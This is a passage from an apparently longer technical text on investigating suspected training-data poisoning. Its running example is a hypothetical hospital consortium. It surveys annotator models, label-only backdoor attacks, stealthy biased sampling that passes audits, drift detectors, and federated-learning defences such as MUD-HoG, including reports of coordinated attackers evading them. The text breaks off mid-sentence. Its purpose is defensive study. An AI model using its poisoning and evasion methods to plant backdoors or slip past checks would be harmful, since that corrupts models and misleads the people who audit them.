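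Wei and colleagues collected new labels for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Three workers labelled each image, for a base payment of three cents per ten images. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong, and a majority vote reduced this to 9%. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images and were all correct on 59.79%, so all three chose the same wrong class for about 240 images. Agreement among several readers is therefore good evidence that a label is correct, but not proof, and this also applies to the re-reading of Hospital C's images.

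The mistakes clustered among similar classes. Workers confused trucks and automobiles roughly 25% to 30% of the time, far more often than most other pairs. They also mislabeled trucks as automobiles and deer as horses more often than the reverse. Honest errors can therefore run mainly in one direction, even when nobody stands to gain from it.

Class alone did not explain the pattern either. Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into five clusters of similar pictures. The errors differed so much between clusters that, if the noise had depended only on class, the chance of such a result would have been about 2 in 10³⁶. People made more mistakes on ambiguous images, and models memorised these mistakes more readily than artificial ones.

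### How deliberate flipping differs

Deliberate label flipping tends to concentrate on one target class, and it can affect easy images as well as hard ones. Someone who wants a model to miss pneumonia will change "pneumonia" labels to "clear" but has no reason to change "clear" to "pneumonia". They also have no reason to skip the obvious cases, which a competent radiologist would rarely get wrong.

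Investigators can test whether the mislabelled images were hard to classify by giving them to several readers who don't know the original labels. If the readers find them as easy as correctly labelled images, difficulty does not explain the errors. If the readers find them harder, the result is less informative, because a careful attacker could flip only borderline cases. Errors on easy images do not prove intent either, because a faulty program that assigns labels without using the image content mislabels obvious and subtle cases alike.

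People are fairly good at noticing altered labels. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in which professional annotators each inspected 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of which the researchers had poisoned, and marked those that looked wrong. The annotators caught 91.67% of the poison when only the labels had changed, and about as much when both the images and the labels had changed, but they missed most clean-label poison.

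They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images by mistake. When poison is rare, such mistakes can outnumber the correct flags. At the same rates, a search through Hospital C's 20,000 images would catch about 202 of the 220 wrong labels and flag about 1,800 other images. Medical readers might do better or worse, since the experiment used only small photographs of everyday things.

The annotators checked only whether the label fitted the picture, so a high detection rate for altered labels does not measure how well people can recognise intent.

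### Modelling the annotator

Patterns across many labels can reveal more than a single mistake can. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed describing each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the annotator gives each label to items of each true class. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) explains and extends the method. With two classes, such as "pneumonia" and "clear", two numbers are enough to describe an annotator. Sensitivity, α, is the probability that the annotator writes "pneumonia" when the patient has it, and specificity, β, is the probability that the annotator writes "clear" when the patient does not.

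Nobody knows the true classes at the start, so the method estimates them together with the annotators' reliability:

1. For each image i, take the share of annotators who wrote "pneumonia" as a first estimate μ_i of the probability that the image shows it.
2. Use these estimates to calculate every annotator's α and β, and the overall share p of images with pneumonia. For example, an annotator's sensitivity is α = Σ μ_i y_i / Σ μ_i, where y_i is 1 if that annotator wrote "pneumonia" and 0 otherwise.
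3. Recalculate the probability for each image, taking the annotators' reliability into account: μ_i = a_i p / (a_i p + b_i (1 − p)). Here a_i is the probability of the labels the image received if it shows pneumonia, and b_i is their probability if it does not.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose one careful reader, with α and β both 0.95, writes "pneumonia". Two others, who write "clear" 95% of the time whatever the image shows, both write "clear". A majority vote would give "clear". But if half of all images show pneumonia, then a_i = 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 and b_i = 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045, so the probability of pneumonia is 95%. The two careless votes have no effect because they are equally likely whether or not the image shows pneumonia.

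Raykar and Yu score an annotator as (α + β − 1)², which is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one whose labels have no connection with the images. They call an annotator who scores 0 a spammer, whether it is a person who misunderstood the task, a person who didn't look at the images, or a computer program. If α + β is below 1, the annotator is wrong more often than chance, and they call this malicious. Such labels are still useful, because reversing them gives good ones.

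The first five rows below use invented figures. The last compares Hospital C's labels on the 400 marked images with the blind re-reading.

| Annotator | Sensitivity α | Specificity β | α + β − 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Biased towards "clear" | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Guesses at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always writes "clear" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
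| Adversarial, swaps both labels | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.92 | 0.85 |
| Hospital C, marked images | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Hospital C's labels look like the work of someone who hardly glanced at the marked images and wrote "clear" on nearly all of them. They don't look malicious in Raykar and Yu's sense, which would also require C to have called many healthy lungs diseased. A saboteur who wanted the model to miss pneumonia would have no reason to do that, so a targeted attacker and a lazy annotator can have nearly the same confusion matrix.

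Calculating the matrix from too many images can also hide the problem. C's whole contribution contains 612 wrong labels out of 20,000, or about 3%, which would not raise concern. In the basic model, an annotator's error rates are the same on every image, which is wrong when the errors are concentrated on one machine or one ward.

Some models are designed to estimate motive directly. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013) estimates a worker's skill and intention as separate quantities, along with the correct answers. But "intention" in such a model describes how someone labels and doesn't establish what they wanted.

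### Low-effort work

Labelling is often badly paid, and *Minority Reports* (2025) notes that some workers lose interest or submit low-effort answers. Such answers can amount to fabrication. Wei and colleagues guarded against this by blocking workers whose answers followed a fixed or regular pattern.

*Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) lists several such strategies. A worker may give every task the answer that is usually right, label the first few tasks carefully and the rest at random, or give the same answer to every task of a certain type. The paper cites a 2011 study that found similar behaviour among real workers.

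One proposed method finds unusual workers by penalising disagreement. Suppose workers label images "pneumonia" or "clear". When an image receives both labels, the workers who chose each label split one penalty point equally. If nine people wrote "clear" and one wrote "pneumonia", the nine get 1/9 of a point each and the other person gets a full point. A worker's score is their average penalty over the images they labelled. In tests on five real datasets, removing up to ten workers with this method and a related one made the combined labels 9.8% more accurate on average.

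Jagabathula and colleagues call workers "adversarial" if their labels do not follow the same statistical model as the honest workers' labels. The term is misleading because it includes someone who labels every image "clear" only to finish early. Such a worker is also hard to catch when most patients are healthy, because if 98% of the images really are clear, 98% of his labels are correct.

The method works only if most workers are honest. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that even then, sophisticated adversaries can make themselves indistinguishable from an equally large group of honest workers who never make a mistake. Guessing which group is which from the labels alone would be no more accurate than chance.

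The order of the labels can help with less sophisticated workers. Suppose a contractor read Hospital C's marked images properly at first and then wrote "clear" on the rest. Since 60% of the images show pneumonia, his 20 correct "pneumonia" labels would fall within about the first 33 images. If they are scattered throughout the batch, this explanation is much less likely.

### Eight expected errors and 220 found

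At C's usual error rate of 2%, the 400 marked images should contain 400 × 0.02 = 8 wrong labels. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation would be √(400 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 2.8, so counts above about 16 would be very rare. The re-reading found 220, and under these assumptions the probability of a count at least that high is below 1 in 10²⁵⁵.

That calculation uses C's overall rate, and the marked images could be harder to read than the rest. Even so, random error is not a credible explanation. A reader who tossed a coin for every image would miss about 120 of the 240 pneumonia cases, with a standard deviation of 7.7, so 220 misses would be about 13 standard deviations above that average. Such a reader would also call about 80 of the 160 healthy patients ill, and C made no mistakes of that kind.

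The two calculations do not show that C acted deliberately, because both assume that the labels went wrong independently, and a single fault can affect hundreds of labels at once.

Suppose C's import program reads the radiologist's report for each X-ray and writes "clear" when the report is blank. Suppose also that the machine that stamps the marker belongs to a ward where reports arrive late, and that 11 in 12 were still blank when the program ran. The program would then have labelled 220 of the 240 pneumonia cases "clear" and the other 20, which had reports, correctly. It would also have labelled all 160 healthy patients "clear", which is correct whether or not their reports had arrived. These results match every number in the re-reading.

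Within the marked images, the label noise is class-dependent, with an error rate of 92% for pneumonia and zero for healthy lungs. Diochnos notes that models of class-dependent noise usually require the two rates to add up to less than 1, so one of them can be well above one half. Such noise can also arise when an earlier model supplies the labels and is systematically wrong about some kinds of input. Another innocent explanation could therefore be that C used a diagnostic program that worked badly on images from one machine.

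A saboteur who changed 220 labels by hand would produce the same table. To distinguish sabotage from blank reports, investigators can check whether the other diagnoses on those images are also wrong. A chest X-ray may show an enlarged heart, a broken rib or fluid around the lungs, and a blank report would omit all of these findings. A saboteur targeting pneumonia would probably leave the other labels unchanged.

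If new readers found an enlarged heart on 48 of the marked images, for instance, C's labels should have missed about 44 of them if the import fault was the cause. An attack on the pneumonia labels alone would leave about one error, at C's usual rate of 2%. If the consortium's files contain only the pneumonia label, investigators would need the fuller set of labels from C.

A contractor who wrote "clear" without looking would miss other diagnoses as well as pneumonia. Errors across all diagnoses would therefore favour a general fault or careless work over targeted flipping, while errors confined to pneumonia would favour flipping. The check could mislead in both directions, because an attacker might blank out whole reports to make his work look like a fault, and a program might handle pneumonia in a separate field that failed by itself. How likely intent is also depends on the other evidence.

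### Backdoors from labels alone

Hospital C's case at least has a visible marker to investigate. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing labels without altering any training images. They changed 1,000 labels in CIFAR-10, or 2% of them. The model then gave the attacker's chosen answer for 99.4% of test images with the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 1.8%.

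In such a case, the training images would contain no mark to compare with a hospital's archive or trace to a scanner. The wrong labels would also be easy to overlook, since the paid workers in Wei and colleagues' experiment got 9% of the images wrong even after a majority vote. A normal error rate therefore doesn't rule out an attack, but it does limit what one contributor could do in this way. Changing 2% of the consortium's 200,000 labels would take 4,000 wrong labels, and C has only 612 in total. But 2% is only the share that worked in one experiment, and a smaller share might also work.

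Jha and colleagues also planted backdoors through labels supplied by another model. A contributor who labels data with a program from someone else can therefore pass on a backdoor unknowingly if that program has been tampered with.

### Labels without a right answer

All of these methods compare a label with the true label, or with the best available estimate of it. This comparison is difficult for preference labels used to train language models, where a person reads two answers and picks the better one. One careful person may prefer a short answer and another a thorough one. Neither has made an error, so there is no true class to use for the rows of a confusion matrix.

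Jagabathula and colleagues treat the majority opinion as correct on subjective questions. This is convenient for combining labels but risky for judging annotators, because a group with an unusual but sincere view would be penalized on every question where they differed from the rest. Since they agree with one another, they might also look like a coordinated attack. It would be fairer to ask them to label some of the same pairs again and explain their choices. Consistent answers with sensible reasons would be evidence of honest disagreement, although a well-prepared attacker could supply those too.

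Medical labels can raise a milder form of the same problem. If one hospital calls a faint shadow pneumonia and another waits for a clearer sign, reviewers who re-read the images blind will mark many of one hospital's labels as errors, even though those labels follow its policy. Investigators should therefore ask for each hospital's labelling rules before they count any label as a mistake.

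## Skewed or changing data: sampling bias, distribution shift and deliberate selection

A contributor can also harm a model using only correctly labelled data. Suppose the machine that produces Hospital C's marked images has taken 1,000 X-rays, 600 that show pneumonia and 400 that don't, and C chooses 400 of them for the consortium. If it sends 380 images without pneumonia and 20 with it, all correctly labelled, 95% of the marked images will be labelled "clear". The 220 wrong labels in the original case created the same association between the marker and "clear", so the model would probably learn the same backdoor. But a blind re-reading would find no mistakes, and every image would match its original in C's archive.

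The harm comes from the choice of records, and an honest hospital can make the same choice by accident. It might send only images from patients who have signed a consent form, which excludes those too ill to sign. Similarly, a hospital that contributes only its summer images may send few pneumonia cases.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let X be an image and Y its diagnosis. P_C describes the records from Hospital C, and P describes the patients the model will serve. The two can differ in several ways:

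- In covariate shift, the images differ but the same image would get the same diagnosis anywhere: P_C(X) ≠ P(X), while P_C(Y | X) = P(Y | X). A new scanner that produces higher contrast has this effect.
- In label shift, the diagnoses occur at different rates but each looks the same as elsewhere: P_C(Y) ≠ P(Y), while P_C(X | Y) = P(X | Y). A hospital that sends only winter images may have more pneumonia in its data.
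- In concept shift, the same image gets a different diagnosis: P_C(Y | X) ≠ P(Y | X). Hospitals with different labelling rules for faint shadows are an example.

Concept shift is the hardest to notice. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting cyberattacks, points out that this kind of shift can make a model wrong without changing the observed data. If C's radiologists start counting faint shadows as pneumonia, their X-rays look the same as before.

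Selection alone can skew the data too. Let S = 1 mean that the hospital sent a record. Then

P(X, Y | S = 1) = P(X, Y) · P(S = 1 | X, Y) / P(S = 1).

The term P(S = 1 | X, Y) is the chance that the hospital sends a record with image X and diagnosis Y. If this chance depends only on the image, the result is covariate shift, and if only on the diagnosis, label shift. In the example above, C favours healthy patients among the marked images, which changes what the marker predicts: 60% of the marked images in the archive show pneumonia, but only 5% of those in the sample do. The formula is the same whether a consent rule or a saboteur made the selection.

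*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) sorts changes in data by their causal origin, such as a hidden common cause or the process that produces the labels. In simulations, different origins left distinct patterns in the data. These patterns could help an investigator identify which part of the process changed, but probably not why, because a new diagnostic guideline and a bribed radiologist both change how labels are produced.

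### Samples chosen to pass inspection

*BadSampler* (2024) presents an attack on federated learning that uses only correctly labelled data. The attacker chooses which records to train on so that the shared model forgets what it learned earlier, while the attacker's own training accuracy stays high.

The best evidence on how well such a selection can be hidden comes from research on fairness audits. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) considers an organisation that makes unfair decisions and publishes part of its data as proof that they are fair. The organisation wants a subset that looks fair but still resembles a random sample. The published data are not training data, but a contributor who decides what to hand over has the same opportunity to choose a misleading subset.

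A crude cheat would decide how many people to take from each combination of group and decision, then pick them at random. This tends to distort other features, such as income. The stealthy version uses the same numbers but chooses records that keep the sample close to the full dataset:

minimise W(μ, ν), subject to μ ∈ P(k).

Here ν gives every record the same chance of selection, μ gives the chances the cheater uses, and P(k) is the set of all μ that yield the required numbers k. W is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. For instance, the method might replace an approved loan applicant with a rejected one who earns almost the same.

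Fukuchi and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated loan applicants. The lender approved one group 20 percentage points more often than the other, and the method chose 200 applicants for whom the gap was below 10 points. A checker then compared their incomes with those of 200 independent applicants, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

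D = max_x |F_sample(x) − F_reference(x)|.

Over 100 repetitions, at the best setting for the cheat, the test rejected about 5% of the biased samples. At its 5% significance level, it would reject the same share of honest samples. This was true for all applicants together and within each group, whereas the test caught the crude version more often within the groups. In a second experiment, the method chose 2,000 of 4,000 real defendants scored by COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. At the best setting, its sample was as close to a reference set as a random sample would be.

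The checker in the loan experiment had reference data on incomes and groups but not on the lender's decisions, so it could not test whether approved applicants were less likely to enter the sample. An investigator with access to a hospital's archive could make a similar comparison for patients.

In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) gave the checker the full dataset, including the decisions, and seven statistical tests. They measured fairness by the ratio between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and many rules require at least 0.8. The table shows the highest ratio that any manipulated sample reached while passing all seven tests.

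| Dataset | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (Adult) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Public insurance coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No undetected improvement |
| Simulated bank fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Access to the full data made cheating much harder on the first two datasets, and larger samples also made it harder. The bank data were an exception because only about 1% of the records had the outcome in question, so a few changes were enough. Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors not to let the audited party choose the sample. To follow this advice, a consortium could itself draw records at random from each hospital's archive.

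### Natural and hostile drift

Deliberate selection is harder to recognize when data arrive over months or years, because some change is normal. Engineers use drift detectors, programs that monitor incoming data or a model's errors and signal when the model needs updating. An attacker can insert false data while the real data are stable, so that the model adapts to a change that never happened. False data can also slow the model's response to a real change.

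In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) designed a detector to follow natural drift and resist attacks. They assume that natural drift becomes more common as the stream continues, while attacks may come periodically and usually make up a small share of the records.

The detector is a small neural network that learns a compressed description of recent records. It reconstructs each new batch from that description, and a break in the trend of its reconstruction errors signals drift. To protect it from poisoned data, one addition reduces the influence of records far from the core of their class, and another models noise and switches off inputs that appear corrupted.

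The experiment used six artificial and six real data streams, each with 1 million to 9.6 million records. Since no real examples of hostile drift were available, Korycki and Krawczyk created two kinds of attack. They either gave random wrong labels to between 5% and 25% of the records or inserted 10 to 100 groups of 250 artificial records, with each group forming a consistent false pattern. The new detector beat five existing ones on every stream. Its robustness score averaged 0.82 against wrong labels and 0.75 against false patterns, compared with 0.66 and 0.46 for the existing detector with the best average rank.

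The scores are hard to interpret because the paper defines them as a relative loss of performance, which would make a low score good, but treats high scores as good throughout. The accuracy results are clearer: accuracy did not decline sharply with the new detector, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

The larger problem for assigning blame is that the planted attacks fitted the detector's assumptions. The experiment measured how well the model kept working, but not how often the detector would mistake an honest contributor's unusual data for an attack.

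More recent work gives further reason to interpret drift alarms cautiously. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, flipped labels in a stream of network traffic and counted the alarms from a common detector. With one type of model, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, the detector raised 13 alarms with no poisoning, 13 with 40% of the labels flipped and 10 with all of them flipped. With another type of model, the corresponding counts were 0, 15 and 10. These results come from a single dataset, but they suggest that the number of alarms depends heavily on the model.

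Attackers can also target the drift detector. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, report that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the classifier's data are sound.

### Does a sudden change suggest an attack?

*AI Data Security* is joint guidance from May 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The version published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) calls it crucial to distinguish drift from poisoning and offers a rule of thumb. If changes are slow and gradual, the agencies write, it is "more likely that the model is experiencing data drift". If changes are "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions",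 they consider a deliberate attack more likely, because attackers often want to affect a model quickly and significantly.

The agencies say only "more likely", and the passage is about the inputs and performance of a system already in use. Their list of innocent causes includes some that would be sudden, such as a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres.

A large, abrupt change in the data can happen without an attack. If Hospital C replaces its old scanner on a Monday, every image from the new scanner may differ in contrast from the earlier ones.

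A slow attack can cause the opposite error and go unnoticed. Suppose C sends 100 images a month from one machine, and pneumonia normally appears in 60% of them. Someone then starts replacing pneumonia cases with images of healthy patients, so the share falls by two percentage points a month. Chance alone moves the monthly figure by about five points (one standard deviation), so no single monthly drop looks odd. After 15 months the share is down to 30%, about six standard deviations below normal. Comparing each month only with the previous one could miss this decline, while comparing it with a fixed early period would reveal it. Even then, the cause might be that the ward had begun to treat different patients.

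The agencies' reasoning is also weaker for contributed training data, because a saboteur who supplies it only needs the poison in place before training ends, while someone attacking a running system may need quick results. Nwokoye and colleagues warn that an attacker can add harmful records to a data stream gradually.

Monitoring alone cannot establish whether a change in the data was deliberate. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on fraud detection, describes how, when correct labels arrive late, poisoned records can enter retraining before anyone notices. The evidence is then in the same labels that people would normally use to check the model. A sudden change is easier to investigate in one respect, because it can be dated.

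### Comparing the sample with the archive

The most direct check on selection is to compare what C sent with what it held. For each diagnosis, the inclusion rate is the number of images sent divided by the number in the archive. Nobody has yet inspected C's archive, but if it held the 1,000 marked images supposed above, the rates would be:

| Re-read diagnosis | In C's archive | Sent in the original case | Sent in the selection example |
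|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 600 | 240 (40%) | 20 (3%) |
| No pneumonia | 400 | 160 (40%) | 380 (95%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |

In the original case, the equal rates would not be evidence that C selected images by diagnosis, and investigators could go back to examining the incorrect labels. In the selection example, chance is not a credible explanation, because a random choice of 400 images would include about 240 with pneumonia, with a standard deviation of 7.6.

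Investigators would have to examine the marked images separately, because the 220 missing pneumonia cases would change the share of pneumonia across all 20,000 of C's images by only 1.1 percentage points. But a search through many subgroups will nearly always find a difference somewhere, since 100 comparisons of honest data at the 5% level produce about five false alarms. The difference here is stronger evidence because tracing had already singled out the marked images.

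Both comparisons require information about records C never contributed. Counts by machine and diagnosis are enough to calculate the inclusion rates, provided someone other than C can verify them. Investigators need the unsent records themselves, or a random sample of them, to find out whether C sent only mild cases or only certain age groups.

Unequal inclusion rates do not prove intent. If C says it sent only images from patients who had signed a consent form, investigators can apply that rule to the archive and check whether it selects the same 400 images. If it does, the rule explains the selection, although someone could have chosen the rule because it would skew the sample. If many patients with pneumonia had signed and C still left them out, the omission needs another explanation.

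If the data changed on a particular date, investigators can look for an outside event that fits, such as a new scanner, a software update or an outbreak. They need only the contributed images and a record of the event to start. As with the marker, images from the same machine that the contributor did not send strengthen the check. A matching date is not conclusive either, because an insider who knows when a new scanner will arrive could begin an attack that day.

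Investigators can also check whether similar contributors' data shifted at the same time, using only what the other hospitals have already contributed. A bad flu season should affect all five hospitals, and a software update should affect every hospital with the same scanner. A change at C alone is a reason to look more closely, but C may be the only hospital with that scanner.

### Why rare populations are most at risk

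These checks work worst for contributors with unusual patients. Suppose a hospital in a mining town sends 250 X-rays of people with silicosis, lung scarring caused by mineral dust. The scars can resemble pneumonia, but the radiologists correctly label the images as negative for it. In the pooled data, these images form a small, consistent group whose labels seem to conflict with those from other contributors.

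Korycki and Krawczyk's simulated attacks also consisted of groups of 250 consistent records. Their detector reduces the influence of records far from the core of their class, which could easily include the miners' X-rays. It assumes that attacks make up a small share of the data, but this doesn't protect an honest group of the same size. The hospital's model updates may look odd for the same reason.

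Comparing a hospital with other contributors doesn't help much, because it may be the only one in the consortium that treats such patients. Small numbers also make inclusion rates unreliable. If a hospital has 12 images of a rare disease and each has an even chance of being selected, it will send two or fewer about 2% of the time. With five hospitals and 20 rare diseases at each, about two of the 100 comparisons would look that skewed by chance.

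Investigators can't simply exempt rare groups, because the bank data show that manipulation is easier to hide when the relevant outcome is rare. A better comparison would be with a hospital outside the consortium that treats similar patients, or with a national disease registry. If miners' X-rays from elsewhere look the same and get the same diagnosis, the contributor's data are unusual because it treats an unusual group of patients.

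## Judging a contributor from training signals when the data cannot be seen

In many consortia, investigators can't look at a hospital's X-rays because the records never leave the hospital or the enclave. This makes it much harder to check whether unusual X-rays are genuine. Investigators have to rely on each contributor's updates, the losses over time, and the results of tests that the contributors have allowed on the hidden data.

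### What investigators still have

In ordinary federated learning, the server can keep every contributor's updates. An update can reveal something about the records used to compute it, so some consortia encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their sum. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) points out that this privacy makes harmful contributors harder to spot.

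When training runs in an enclave, the software there can compute each hospital's updates itself, record the loss on every image, and release only averages or counts.

Bhaskar and colleagues use the losses alone. If ℓ_i(t) is the average loss that contributor i reports in round t, they calculate the relative change

d_i(t) = |ℓ_i(t) − ℓ_i(t−1)| / (ℓ_i(t−1) + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Their method flags a contributor whose loss jumps, or whose loss hardly moves while it is still high. In their test, five contributors trained a model on handwritten digits for 20 rounds, and one of them misreported its losses. The final accuracy was 0.84 with the method and 0.41 without it.

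This gives little evidence about intent. Contributors report their own losses and could misreport them. An enclave that measured the losses itself would prevent that, but it could still miss a poisoner whose records the model learns smoothly, because accurate losses would raise no alarm. The experiment also included no honest contributor with faulty data.

Tests on the hidden data or on the contributors' models can reveal more. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), the server creates a synthetic dataset and measures the loss of each contributor's model on it. One variant treats a contributor as benign only if its loss is below the median, and flags the others as "potentially malicious". If five hospitals had five different losses, this rule would flag three of them no matter how good their data were.

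In Hospital C's case, the enclave could partly replace the blind re-reading by training a model on the other four hospitals' images and applying it to C's. Suppose this model recognises 85% of pneumonia cases and wrongly finds pneumonia in 10% of healthy lungs. Among the 380 marked images that C labelled "clear", it would find pneumonia in about 0.85 × 220 + 0.10 × 160 = 203, or 53%. Among C's unmarked "clear" images, it would find pneumonia in about 12% if 2% of those labels are wrong. The enclave would need to release only the two percentages. The difference between them would suggest that the defect lies in the marked images, although the model's results might also differ from C's labels because its training included no images from C's machine.

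Contributors need to approve such tests with care, because answers that are harmless on their own can expose a patient when someone combines them. If two counts cover the same images except for one, the difference between them reveals the result for that image.

### How MUD-HoG sorts contributors

Many defences for federated learning divide contributors into normal and malicious. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta, Luo and colleagues, 2022) adds a third group, unreliable contributors, who are honest but have some low-quality data, such as blurred pictures from a cheap camera. Its method, MUD-HoG, uses only the contributors' updates.

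It keeps two summaries of each contributor's updates. Let g_t^(i) be contributor i's update in round t, and let τ be the current round. The short history is the average of the last l updates, with l = 3 in the experiments:

A_i = (1/l) Σ g_t^(i), for t from τ − l to τ − 1.

The long history is the sum of all updates so far:

L_i = Σ g_t^(i), for t from 1 to τ − 1.

The short history smooths out the chance variation of a single round, and the long history makes small but steady differences visible. For instance, if a contributor pushes the model one unit in the same direction every round, random variation of three units per round will hide the push at first. After 36 rounds, the pushes add up to 36 units, while independent random variation adds up to about 3 × √36 = 18.

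MUD-HoG then sorts the contributors in four steps:

1. It computes the median short history of all contributors, and the cosine of the angle between this median and each contributor's own short history. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A contributor with a negative cosine counts as a sign-flipping attacker, meaning one that reverses its updates before sending them.
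2. It clusters the remaining short histories into a larger and a smaller group. For each contributor in the smaller group, it measures the straight-line distance to the larger group's median. It sorts these distances and draws a boundary in the middle of the largest gap, so distances of 2, 3, 9 and 10 would give a boundary of 6. Contributors beyond the boundary count as attackers who add random noise to their updates, and the rest stay in for the next step.
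3. It divides the remaining long histories into two clusters. The smaller cluster counts as targeted attackers, such as label flippers.
4. It computes a new median short history for the contributors still left and finds the largest gap in their cosines. Those below the gap count as unreliable and those above it as normal.

The method classifies a contributor as malicious only after flagging it in two consecutive rounds. It then excludes that contributor's updates, while still using updates from unreliable contributors at a reduced weight.

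### What the experiments found

Gupta and colleagues divided MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) among 40 contributors and trained for 40 rounds. Between 12.5% and 47.5% of the contributors were malicious, and up to 10% were unreliable. Some malicious contributors flipped labels, either by relabelling every 1 as a 7, or all trousers as sneakers, or by moving three classes into one. To simulate unreliable contributors, the researchers blurred half of their images and had them train on a random 30% of their data.

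The detection ratio is the share of rounds in which the method correctly identified the contributors of a given type. It could not exceed 90%, because the method needs several rounds before it can reach a firm decision. These are the results with 27.5% malicious contributors:

| Type of contributor | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-flipping attackers | 90% | 90% |
| Noise-adding attackers | 90% | 90% |
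| Label flippers, one class | 87.5% | 85% |
| Label flippers, three classes | 90% | 85% |
| Unreliable | 87.5% | 85% |

Each round counts for 2.5 percentage points, so the lower figures correspond to a delay of one or two rounds. MUD-HoG had detected every type by round 6, and the ratios suggest that it kept detecting them until the end.

These are very good results for simulated contributors, though the detection ratio doesn't count honest contributors whom the method wrongly accused. The paper also reports precision and recall, but only for the shared model's image classification.

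### Why an honest hospital could look malicious

The honest faults in this experiment were easy to tell from the attacks. A blurred image contains less information, but its label is still correct, so it does not push the model towards one particular mistake the way a flipped label does. MUD-HoG therefore separated poor images from wrong labels, and only the attackers had wrong labels here.

Gupta and colleagues did not test an honest contributor with a systematic labelling fault, so what follows is an inference from their definitions. Identical records should produce identical updates, apart from chance differences in training, as with the bananas labelled "cucumber". A hospital whose faulty import program labels every pneumonia case "clear" should therefore build up the same long history as a saboteur who typed in those labels.

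Step 3 also risks misclassifying honest contributors, because it always divides contributors into two clusters and the published procedure does not allow for there being no targeted attackers. Every experiment included at least three label flippers, so this problem could not show up. In a consortium of five honest hospitals, the step would presumably put one or two of them in the smaller cluster and treat them as attackers.

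The first two steps provide better evidence of interference, because blurred images or wrong labels are unlikely to reverse an update or add random noise to it. But both can also happen by accident or for a good reason. A programmer who subtracts the old and new parameters in the wrong order reverses the update, and a hospital may add noise to protect its patients' privacy. If training takes place in an enclave that computes the updates itself, contributors cannot alter them, and only problems in the data remain.

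MUD-HoG might not flag Hospital C, because C's updates would probably look much like those of the other hospitals. Gupta and colleagues explicitly left out backdoors. Their simulated label flippers also changed every record in at least one of ten classes, whereas C's 220 wrong labels on marked images make up only 1.1% of its data.

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports that coordinated attackers who adapted their behaviour evaded MUD-HoG and badly damaged the shared model. A contributor that passes a test like MUD-HoG may still be malicious.

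### Unusual but honest contributors

The hospital in the mining town has the opposite problem. Its labels are correct, but its silicosis images push the model slightly in an unusual direction every round, and the long history adds up these pushes. MUD-HoG could classify the hospital as a targeted attacker, depending on how different the images are.

The experiments provide little evidence about hospitals with unusual patients, such as the mining hospital, because the contributors tested had ordinary data in unusual proportions. Gupta and colleagues gave contributors different mixes of classes, and *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* included contributors with images from only three classes.

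Gupta and colleagues argue against automatically excluding unreliable contributors, because one with poor images may still have valuable examples of rare classes that the others lack.

An approved test could help protect the mining hospital. The consortium would train one model with the hospital's data and one without, then test both on silicosis images from a hospital outside the consortium. If the first model does better, the data are useful for these patients and the unusual updates have an innocent explanation. C's marked images would probably fail a similar test, because a model trained on them should do worse on correctly labelled images with the marker. That result would confirm that the data are harmful, but it wouldn't explain why they are.

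### How quickly a model learns each record

Updates describe a contributor's data as a whole, whereas the loss on a single record shows how quickly the model learns it. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) used record-level loss to study planted backdoors. The researchers poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and compared the average loss on poisoned and clean images after each epoch, or full pass through the training data.

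The loss fell much faster on the poisoned images in all nine cases, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. A trigger that nearly always comes with the same label is easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog. More effective attacks and larger shares of poisoned images made the loss fall even faster.

Investigators can't simply pick out the images with the lowest loss. These are averages, and some poisoned images still have a high loss. After about 20 epochs, many clean images have a low loss too. Li and colleagues therefore increase the contrast by training on

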